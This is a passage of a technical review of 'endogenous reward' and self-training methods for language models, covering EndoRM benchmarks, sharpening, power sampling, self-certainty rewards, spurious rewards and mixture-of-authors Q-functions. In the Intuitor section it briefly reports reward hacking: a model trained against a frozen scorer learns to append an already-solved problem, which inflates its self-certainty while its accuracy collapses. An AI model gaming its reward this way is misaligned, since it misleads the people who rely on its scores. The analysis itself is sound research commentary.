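If the second token's reward is weighted by 0.5, the logits that solve the two-step example give a total reward of 0.5 for aa and 1 for ba. Lowering both logits in the state after an opening a by 3 doesn't change the model's output probabilities. But it changes the rewards for the two tokens of aa to 3 and −2, for a weighted total of 2, so aa now ranks above ba.

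The benchmark scores therefore don't directly test either the reward in the theorems or ranking by likelihood. The main comparison also leaves out the obvious baseline, the response's log-probability with and without the same weights. That baseline would show whether the soft values add anything useful.

### Results on RM-Bench

The main test is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's response with a weaker model's, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the stronger model's style. In *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote most of both the correct and incorrect responses. Each response also has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting.

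A comparison is easy when the correct response is more elaborate in style, normal when the two styles match, and hard when the wrong response is more elaborate. Random guessing scores 50%.

Li and colleagues call their method EndoRM and apply it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compare it with trained reward models and with three ways of prompting the same Qwen model to judge responses. In the generative verifier method, the model judges whether a response is good. In the pairwise method it picks the better of two responses, and in the pointwise method it scores a response from 1 to 10.

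| Comparisons | EndoRM | Generative verifier | Pairwise verdict | Pointwise score | Skywork-Reward-8B (trained) | Nemotron-340B (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Math | 56.7 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 29.8 | 60.6 | 59.8 |
| Code | 53.2 | 36.8 | 50.6 | 15.5 | 54.5 | 59.4 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 87.5 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 | 89.0 | 81.0 |
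| Normal | 74.4 | 65.3 | 62.3 | 43.8 | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 46.6 | 56.1 |
| Average | 70.2 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 |

EndoRM beats the best method that needs no reward training by 5.6 points and matches the best trained model in the comparison. Its lead over Skywork is only 0.1 points, and the two averages seem to use different weights. Skywork's average weights the four subjects equally, which would give EndoRM 71.5. EndoRM's reported average is closer to one weighted by the number of test prompts in each subject, which would give EndoRM 70.3 and Skywork 72.1, so the order depends on the weighting.

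EndoRM's high average comes mainly from chat, where it beats every other method by at least 13 points. Liu and colleagues created the wrong chat responses by prompting GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct ones. Inserted errors are likely to be improbable text, which a likelihood-based score should detect. EndoRM scores only 56.7% on math and 53.2% on code, where the wrong responses are ordinary failed attempts by GPT-4o. The same Qwen model does slightly better on math when asked directly whether a response is good.

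On hard comparisons, EndoRM scores slightly below chance and lower than all three verdict methods, so an elaborate style can still outweigh a factual error. The pointwise method is a weak baseline for the other comparisons. It gives only whole-number scores, so ties are likely, and the benchmark counts a tie as a mistake. This may explain why the method scores far below chance on code.

### The benchmark model had preference training

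Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had further training after pretraining. Its developers fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 instruction models on more than a million examples, then trained them with DPO and GRPO. They report that this post-training made the models' responses much more appealing to people.

The RM-Bench result is therefore weak evidence about what next-token prediction alone produces. The equivalence theorem requires logits that maximize the likelihood of the training text, and neither DPO nor GRPO trains for that. The model's 91.2% score on safety, where the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, could be due in large part to its training as an assistant. Running the same test on the Qwen2.5-7B base model would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

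Li and colleagues suggest that developers could strengthen the endogenous reward by adding existing preference data to pretraining or fine-tuning. That may well work, but developers would still need the preference data.

### Changing the reward with a prompt

In two more tests, the model receives instructions about what kind of response to prefer. On Multifaceted-Bench, which covers many user preferences, EndoRM averages 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the pairwise method. Its lead varies from about 7 points on one subset to 0.3 on another.

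The other test uses preferences from four fields. Li and colleagues made four versions of EndoRM by changing only the system prompt, the instruction that comes before the user's question. They then tested each version on all four fields:

| Prompt | Academy | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
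| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

Every version does best in its own field, and the literature and entertainment versions do much worse than chance in other fields. The paper presents this as evidence of a judge that can follow instructions. We would also expect the pattern from likelihood alone, because an instruction to write like an academic makes academic prose more probable. The result is still useful, since a developer can adjust the score without collecting new data. But matching a requested style is easier than recognizing a correct answer, which this test doesn't measure.

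### Training on the endogenous reward

For the reinforcement learning experiment, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that is closer to the kind their theorems describe. A frozen copy of the model supplied the reward while the model trained on math problems, with a KL weight of 0.01 and responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
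| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

All five scores rose, though the reward used no answer labels. But the comparison has no run with a random reward or a reward that only encourages a consistent format, so we can't tell how much the content of the endogenous reward contributed.

In the published example, the original model sets up the right inequality for a problem about a cubic equation. It then writes a Python program, invents an output of 0.0 and continues from it. After training, the model gives a short, clear solution. Learning to avoid code that it can't run might improve the model's scores even if its mathematical judgment didn't improve. The weighting would favor this kind of change, because the reward depends mostly on how a response begins.

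The result also contrasts with the experiments in *Beyond Imitation*, where further training on a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities alone made all four models worse. The models, tests and weighting all differ, so the two results may be compatible. Together they suggest training on a model's own likelihood helps in some settings and hurts in others, which we wouldn't expect from a general theorem about improvement.

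### Proposed uses and acknowledged limits

Li and colleagues also propose using the endogenous reward to train a small model from a large one. The small model would write its own responses and receive rewards based on the large model's logits. The total reward for a response is the large model's log-probability for it plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If we add the small model's entropy with weight α = 1, maximizing the total is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the small model to the large one. The small model would still learn to imitate the large one, but on text it wrote itself. Without the entropy term, it would learn to write only the large model's most likely responses.

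The main limit the paper acknowledges is that the reward comes from what the model learned from its training text. If that text contained biases or falsehoods, the reward could favor repeating them, and reinforcement learning could make them worse. The paper suggests using the endogenous reward for most of the feedback and adding occasional corrections from people or a system of rules. This would reintroduce an outside reward, though perhaps a much cheaper one.

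The preprint describes its experiments as initial results, with more promised for later versions. Its public record lists only the June 2025 version.

### Later accounts and tests

Some later surveys repeat the claim with few reservations. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports as a finding that any model trained on next-token prediction contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the conditions that the training text comes from nearly optimal experts and that transitions are deterministic. The algebra doesn't depend on the quality of the writers and holds equally for a collection of bad answers. Their quality matters only if we want the extracted reward to favor good answers.

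The endogenous reward scores exact tokens, so it may share the weakness on paraphrases that Razin and colleagues found in the log-ratios of preference-trained models. They did not test the endogenous reward.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept the derivation but argue that the endogenous reward measures how likely a reasoning step is, not whether it is sound. They call this "mimetic bias". They also tested EndoRM as a baseline on Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times the size of the models in the original experiments. EndoRM raised the model's score on difficult MATH benchmark problems from 46.2% to 53.9%, compared with 48.5% for DPO and 58.4% for a process reward model.

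This independent result supports the claim that training on the endogenous reward can help, but the table's figures need some care. For the separate Level 4 and Level 5 scores to average to the overall score, Level 4 would have to make up 59% of the problems in the base model's row but 65% in EndoRM's.

Chen and colleagues' own method, LC-ERD, scored 65.2%. It samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check, and adds to the endogenous reward a term for agreement with the solutions it kept. This term has the form of potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy if the potential is fixed. A separate loss pulls the model's logits toward those of the solutions that passed. They describe the method as free of external supervision, but the check supplies information about correctness that EndoRM doesn't have. The 11-point gap between the two methods may therefore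 come more from checking answers than from a better way of reading rewards from logits.

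## What happens when a model is trained on its own likelihood

The total endogenous reward ranks responses to a prompt by likelihood, so training on it makes sense only if the model's more likely responses are also its better ones. Whether they are depends on the model, the task and how long training lasts.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output can't add information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how it might still help. A model can quickly compute the probability of any given response, but finding its most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Ordinary sampling may rarely produce the most likely response, even when that response is a good one.

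Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model toward responses with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. In their theorems, the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, for all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ. A δ below 1/2 is enough for greedy decoding to find that response, because any response with a probability above 1/2 has the most probable token at every step.

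To learn which response is most likely, an algorithm first has to come across it. The coverage coefficient measures how hard this is:

C = E[1/π(most likely response | prompt)]

The average is over prompts, and the quantity inside the brackets is the expected number of samples needed to get the most likely response to a single prompt. It is 1.87 in the two-step example, and a million if that response has a one-in-a-million chance. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε².

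A simple method comes close to this limit. It samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on the responses it kept. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the distribution of those responses. Another method uses reinforcement learning, with the log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty toward the original model. Its exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to

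π(response | prompt)^(1 + 1/β)

For some classes of models, a version that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C.

These guarantees cover only how much sampling it takes to reach the most likely response. Experiments are needed to test whether that response is correct.

### Choosing the most likely of 50 responses

Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most likely one, using seven models and six sets of questions on math, logic and science. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and question set. The results were mixed compared with greedy decoding, though each model improved on at least one set and each set had at least one model that improved. In most cases, 10 or 20 samples were enough.

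More samples sometimes lowered accuracy. One cause was that the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. Another was that the likeliest responses could be too short. On grade-school math, GPT-3.5's likeliest responses left out the reasoning needed to reach the right answer.

In every combination, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. But these comparisons pooled all the questions, so easy questions may account for part of the difference.

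Majority voting generally produced larger gains than choosing the most likely response. It adds up the probabilities of all the responses that reach the same final answer. In the example about the capital of Australia, the most likely single response was Sydney, but majority voting would choose Canberra, because the ten responses that say Canberra have a combined probability of 60%.

Fine-tuning on the most likely responses also raised accuracy in the four cases tested. Compared with greedy decoding, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gained 19% on MATH, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school math. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a margin of error of almost 6%. Huang and colleagues had picked pairs of models and tasks where choosing among 50 responses looked promising, and they report the best checkpoint from each run. The results show that a model can learn to sharpen its output, but not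 how often this would help.

### Sampling from a power of the distribution

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) sharpens a model without training it. The method raises the probability of each complete response to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 4, the resulting distribution solves Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning problem with β = 1/3. It is also what a soft-optimal policy would become if its temperature were divided by 4 and its reward stayed the same.

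Sampling each token at a temperature of 1/4 gives a different distribution from sharpening whole texts. In a variation on Karan and Du's example, a model writes ab with probability 0.4, and ba and bb with probability 0.3 each. Sharpening token by token gives the opening a a weight of 0.4⁴ and b a weight of 0.6⁴, so the model opens with a only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole texts gives a the same weight but b a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the model opens with a 61% of the time. The opening b was originally more probable only because it begins two texts, each less likely than ab.

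Rescaling the powers exactly would require the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du instead start with a draft, pick a random position and rewrite everything after it. They then keep either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on the two versions' probabilities. With enough repetition, the result approaches a sample from the power distribution. They make ten attempts for each block of 192 tokens, so on MATH-500 they generate almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

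The method was compared with GRPO training on math problems with known answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
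| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on math for the Qwen models and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training didn't cover. Low temperature alone accounted for much of the gain over the base model, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. The 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO had made that model worse.

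Solutions from power sampling also stayed varied. As the number of attempts per problem increased, GRPO's success rate leveled off, while power sampling's was higher and eventually matched the base model's.

A later test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) was less favorable. It used the same settings but compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The gain on MATH-500 was only 2.35 to 3.50 points across three base models. On the harder AIME 2025, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.58% to 13.75%, but greedy decoding reached 13.33%. Models trained by reinforcement learning outperformed power sampling by about 5 to 14 points in four combinations of model and benchmark. Sharpening can therefore explain only part of reinforcement learning's gains in those cases.

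The amount of computation is easier to reduce. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the original mainly at a few tokens where the model is uncertain. They made sampling up to 12.6 times as fast, with similar or better accuracy, by concentrating the rewriting on those tokens.

### Empty translations and common mistakes

Researchers in machine translation had already found that a model's most likely output can be useless. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search for the most likely translation and ran it on a standard English–German test set. For more than half the sentences, the most likely translation was empty. Beam search kept translations usable because it usually missed the most likely output, even with 100 beams. In an experiment in the survey *Neural Machine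 Translation* (2019), quality peaked at ten beams; with more, the translations became too short.

The cause is the same bias toward short text that made "I don't know" more likely than a careful 300-token answer in the earlier example. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this bias, but it can favor repetition, since a phrase that has appeared several times becomes easy to predict.

Likelihood also favors common mistakes. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it may give the wrong answer more often than the right one in every phrasing. Majority voting can't correct this. If the model in the earlier example answered Sydney 60% of the time, both methods would choose Sydney.

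### Rewarding confidence

Some training methods reward other measures of a model's confidence. Intuitor, the method in Zhao, Kang and colleagues' *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses "self-certainty", which is the average over a response's tokens of

KL(uniform ‖ π(·|s))

Self-certainty is high when the next-token distribution is far from uniform. It depends on how confident the model was at each step, but not directly on whether it picked the likely token. In the two-step example, ba and bb have the same self-certainty, 0.229, because the same two distributions produce both, but ba has a reward of 2 and bb has a reward of 0. In longer texts, an unlikely token can still affect the score by making the model less certain about what follows.

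Zhao and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 math problems, replacing the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with two tests of math followed by two of programming:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
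| GRPO with the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor did slightly worse than GRPO on math and better on programming, without using any correct answers. Some of the improvement came from learning to respond in a usable form. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts and solved 0.2% of GSM8K. After training with Intuitor, it solved 71.1%. The reward contains no mathematics, so it is implausible that the whole gain came from new mathematical knowledge.

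When a frozen copy of the original model supplied the score, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised its self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in these runs. The endogenous-reward experiment also used a frozen scorer, but with a different reward.

### When the gains reverse

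*No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several internal rewards and found that they could match or outperform rewards for correct answers early in training. The internal rewards did little for models that had already been instruction-tuned.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) followed such training for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with five internal rewards. Accuracy rose at first and later fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per problem, but results eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Training with the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

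The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to answers that were too short. Rewarding low entropy or a high average log-probability per token led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly.

He et al. explain the decline under majority voting with a short calculation. The reward is 1 for responses that give the most common answer and 0 for the rest. With a KL penalty of weight β toward the current model, the best update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β). If β = 1 and that answer starts with a probability of 0.4, two such updates raise it to 0.64 and then 0.83. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Real updates are smaller, but as long as the same answer remains the most common, its probability approaches 1.

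The model was trained separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The number of training problems determined whether a model collapsed. With majority voting, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more raised the reward but lowered accuracy. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. This makes internal rewards better suited to adapting a model to a particular small set of questions than to large-scale training. Most of their runs used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the thresholds may differ for larger ones.

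Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing under majority voting gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth of the tokens needed for the ordinary training and required no answer labels.

In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the most common answer was almost always wrong. Training on those wrong answers still improved the model's scores on two other math tests, which doesn't fit the idea that internal rewards work by identifying correct answers.

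### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
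| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about the responses, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models usually improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

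Part of the gain comes from the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share of solutions with code to around 90%.

In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping favors behavior that is already common. For example, if an update can raise a probability by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1.

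*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two other explanations and considers the question open. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that training on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards had very different effects depending on whether the prompt included a math instruction.

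Memorization would also affect the sharpening results. A memorized solution is likely to have a high probability, so searching for high-probability responses would find it. This could make likelihood seem a better guide to correctness on MATH-500 than it would be on new problems.

A gain on Qwen2.5-Math is therefore evidence that a reward favors good reasoning only if it exceeds the gain from random rewards in the same setup. The endogenous reward raised that model's MATH-500 score by 4.4 points, but it wasn't compared with random rewards. When Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for Intuitor, training with random rewards collapsed, while the model trained with Intuitor kept improving. They also report gains on Llama and OLMo models, which makes it less likely that Intuitor merely amplified a behavior specific to Qwen.

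## Whose values a pretrained model's Q-function describes

Self-training experiments measure whether a model's likely responses are good, but they don't show whose preferences those responses express. Every full-support policy is soft-optimal for some reward, so the model's log-probabilities always define one. *Generalist Reward Models* attributes that reward to a single expert behind the training text. But real training text has millions of authors, and it includes server logs that nobody wrote and novels full of invented characters. The network trained to predict this text might also have its own aims. If the Q-function describes the values of one of these possible agents, it should predict how that agent would act when circumstances change.

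### Two authors with opposite tastes

Suppose a collection contains only two-word texts made from the words "good" and "bad". Author A writes "good" with probability 0.9 at each step, and author B with probability 0.1. Each author chooses the second word independently of the first. Each author wrote half of the texts, and the texts are not labeled by author.

A model that fits this collection perfectly opens with "good" half the time. If the first word is "good", the author is A with probability 0.9, so the second word is "good" with probability

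0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By symmetry, "bad" also follows "bad" with probability 0.82. At temperature 1, the model's implicit reward for repeating the first word is log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52 higher than for switching. Neither author prefers repetition, since A's reward for "good" is 2.20 higher than for "bad" regardless of the previous word, and B's is 2.20 lower. The model's preference for repetition comes entirely from inference about which author is writing.

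In longer texts, the mixture's Q-values keep shifting as the evidence about the author builds up:

| Words so far | Probability that A is writing | Probability of "good" next | Q(good) − Q(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| good good | 0.988 | 0.890 | 2.09 |
| good bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mixture averages the authors' probabilities, and the log of an average differs from the average of the logs, so the last column can't be found by averaging the authors' Q-functions. An equal-weight average would be zero in every row. Weighting each author by the probability that they are writing gives 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 after one "good", but the correct value is 1.52.

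This matters if someone uses the reward to choose between texts. If we add the two authors' own rewards, all four two-word texts tie, but the mixture's reward ranks "good good" and "bad bad" above "good bad" and "bad good", the texts that contain each author's preferred word once.

Bayes' rule shows exactly what the mixture adds. For a complete text y,

log π_mix(y) = log π_A(y) + log P(A) − log P(A|y)

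The first term on the right is A's own log-probability reward, and the second is the same for every text. The third is a bonus for texts that don't look like A's work. This bonus has the form of potential-based shaping at each token, but its potential isn't zero at the end of the text, so it changes the optimal policy.

We can test whether the 1.52 is a preference by choosing the first word with a coin toss and having a randomly chosen author write the second. An agent that valued repetition would still repeat the first word 82% of the time. The actual authors would match it only 50% of the time, because the coin toss carries no information about who will write next.

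### One author or a population

The Q-function is a single author's only if the context makes clear who is writing. For example, after ten "good"s in a row, the mixture's Q-values are nearly equal to author A's.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that language models can model agents in a narrow sense. An imaginary encyclopedia has A-type authors with one set of beliefs, B-type authors with another, and O-type authors who believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the rest fitted only an O-type author. A linear classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the network's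 initial state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time.

The network had therefore learned to track individual authors. Its articles contradict one another, so Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent with something to communicate.

The Q-function might instead belong to the whole population of authors. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution of human replies u in a context c as

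p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

where z is the speaker's hidden state, such as their emotions, beliefs and goals. They compared seven pretrained models with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models on five collections of conversations. The pretrained models gave human replies about as much probability per token as they gave their own output. The instruction-tuned versions found their own output far more predictable than what people wrote.

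This is good evidence that pretrained models approximate the distribution of human text, but a distribution produced by many people needn't reflect any reward they share. The factor p(z|c) is an inference about the speaker, which is also what made the two-author model repeat itself. It weights people by how much text they write, so someone who posts a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as someone who posts once. A and B would share the mixture's reward only if they valued repetition together, though neither does separately, and the coin-toss test shows that they don't value it together.

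### Fitting several rewards

Another approach, multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning, is to estimate several rewards and infer which one explains each piece of behavior. Standard inverse reinforcement learning works well when a single reward function generated the data, according to *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024), which studies radars that alternate between tasks with a different reward for each.

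*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that each demonstration comes from a softmax policy for one of K rewards. It fits the rewards by expectation-maximization, which alternates between computing the probability that each reward produced each demonstration and refitting the rewards using those probabilities as weights. With the rewards of the true authors, the first step would assign "good good" to A with probability 0.988 and split "good bad" evenly.

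Two-word texts aren't enough to recover the authors. If 40% of the texts came from an author who writes "good" with probability 0.990, and 60% from one who writes it with probability 0.173, the four texts would be just as common as before. Three-word texts would distinguish the two cases, since "good good good" would make up 39.1% of them instead of 36.5%.

A single agent who likes repetition would also fit the texts, however long they are, because a reward that depends on the whole history can reproduce any mixture. We can rule that agent out only by restricting the rewards, for instance by requiring each reward to depend only on the current word.

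The number of rewards is uncertain too. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adjusts the number as it processes the data, while the radar paper starts with a large number and merges rewards that lead to similar behavior. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the active reward change at every step. A model of web text would need at least that much flexibility, because one page can contain an article, a quotation from someone who opposes its view, and an angry comment.

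### Characters and their writers

A prompt can narrow the mixture to a few characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising performer who refines a role as the scene goes on. They build on a 2022 account by the pseudonymous writer janus that distinguishes a simulator from the things it simulates. One language model can continue a saint's diary, a villain's threats or a table of tides, just as the same laws of physics govern people and rocks. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a character can appear to have preferences but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

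Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of 20 questions. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers the player's questions about it. The player then asks what the object was and regenerates the answer several times. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits everything it said before, so it can't have chosen one at the start. They note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording the object in hidden notes.

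A character's preferences can be unsettled in the same way. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits many people, so two runs from one description can produce characters who disagree. The model's probabilities average over all the characters who fit until the text rules most of them out. The Q-function would describe a single character's preferences only if the prompt had enough detail to exclude the others.

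Even when a character is fully described, the recovered reward may reflect the writer's goals rather than the character's. In a detective story, the murderer wants to escape, but the writer usually wants the case solved. A model trained on such stories may give a confession a high probability in the final chapter, and the recovered reward would then favor confessing because it makes a satisfying ending. The system prompts that made the endogenous reward favor academic or literary prose are similarly ambiguous, because they may have evoked a judge with certain tastes or just a style of writing.

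### Text without an author

Andreas acknowledges that training data includes text from automated processes that have no intentions. Suppose a weather station records "wet" or "dry" on two successive days. Half the records start with each word, and the second day matches the first 82% of the time. If we replace "wet" with "good" and "dry" with "bad", a perfect model of these records assigns the same probabilities as the model of A and B, and so has the same implicit reward.

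The 1.52 now reflects how long spells of weather last. It would be the weather's preference only if the weather responded to consequences, for example by raining less once rain caused flooding that it disliked. The records contain no evidence of this, and the algebra is the same for weather records as for texts written by people.

### When a model's own words become evidence

In the two-author example, the model can safely treat its own first word as evidence, because sampling one word at a time gives the same distribution of texts as choosing an author at random and letting that author write both words. Problems arise when the authors had information that the model lacks.

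*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that box. A model is trained on records of the expert's choices, which don't include what the expert knew. When the model acts by itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. It makes this error because every box opened in the records contained a prize.

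One proposed solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about anything that came before them. The model can then learn only from what happens after it acts.

Another simulation involved a gambler choosing among five slot machines. The expert usually knows which machine is best, choosing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08.

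The first imitator's implicit Q-value for machine 3 is now 0.37 higher than for any other machine, even though machine 3 has just failed to pay. This preference comes from neither the expert nor the payouts. The imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the three published runs of this kind, but came to favor the best machine in all three runs with interventions.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives an example from text. A model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author might output "Maxwell" as a guess. The name then becomes part of the text, and the model continues as if a knowledgeable writer had supplied it.

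Douglas and colleagues also describe a related failure that involves future actions. A player chooses a heart or a diamond three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from random players and then generates moves conditioned on winning. It opens with a diamond only a third of the time, because most random players who open with a diamond go on to lose. Yet after opening with a diamond, this model would always choose two more diamonds. They call this predictor-policy incoherence, because the model makes its first choice as if a worse player would make the rest.

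The same probabilities are also soft-optimal for an agent that knows it will play well. Its reward is the log of its chance of winning, and it is subject to a KL penalty with β = 1 for departing from random play. It likes opening with a heart because all four continuations are then equally good. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a player expects mistakes or values having several acceptable continuations.

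Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually fixes the problem. The probability of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round, 2/3 after two, and 4/5 after three. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to optimal play. Retraining also changes whose behavior the probabilities describe, since the random players' mistakes have less influence after each round.

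### The network's own aims

The network itself might have goals. Pretraining trains it to predict text well, so one possible goal is to make text easy to predict. A network with this goal and control over the text could write "good good" every time and predict each word perfectly. But during pretraining the text already exists, and a network that always predicted "good" would do badly on texts that contain "bad". A low training loss is therefore evidence that the network doesn't follow this policy on text like the training data, but it doesn't determine what the network would do elsewhere.

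The implicit reward also differs from the training objective. The objective scores the probabilities that the network assigns to a given text, while the implicit reward scores the words the network might write. In the two-author example, the network does best on the objective when it gives "good" an 82% probability of following "good". An agent that maximized the implicit reward without an entropy term would repeat "good" every time.

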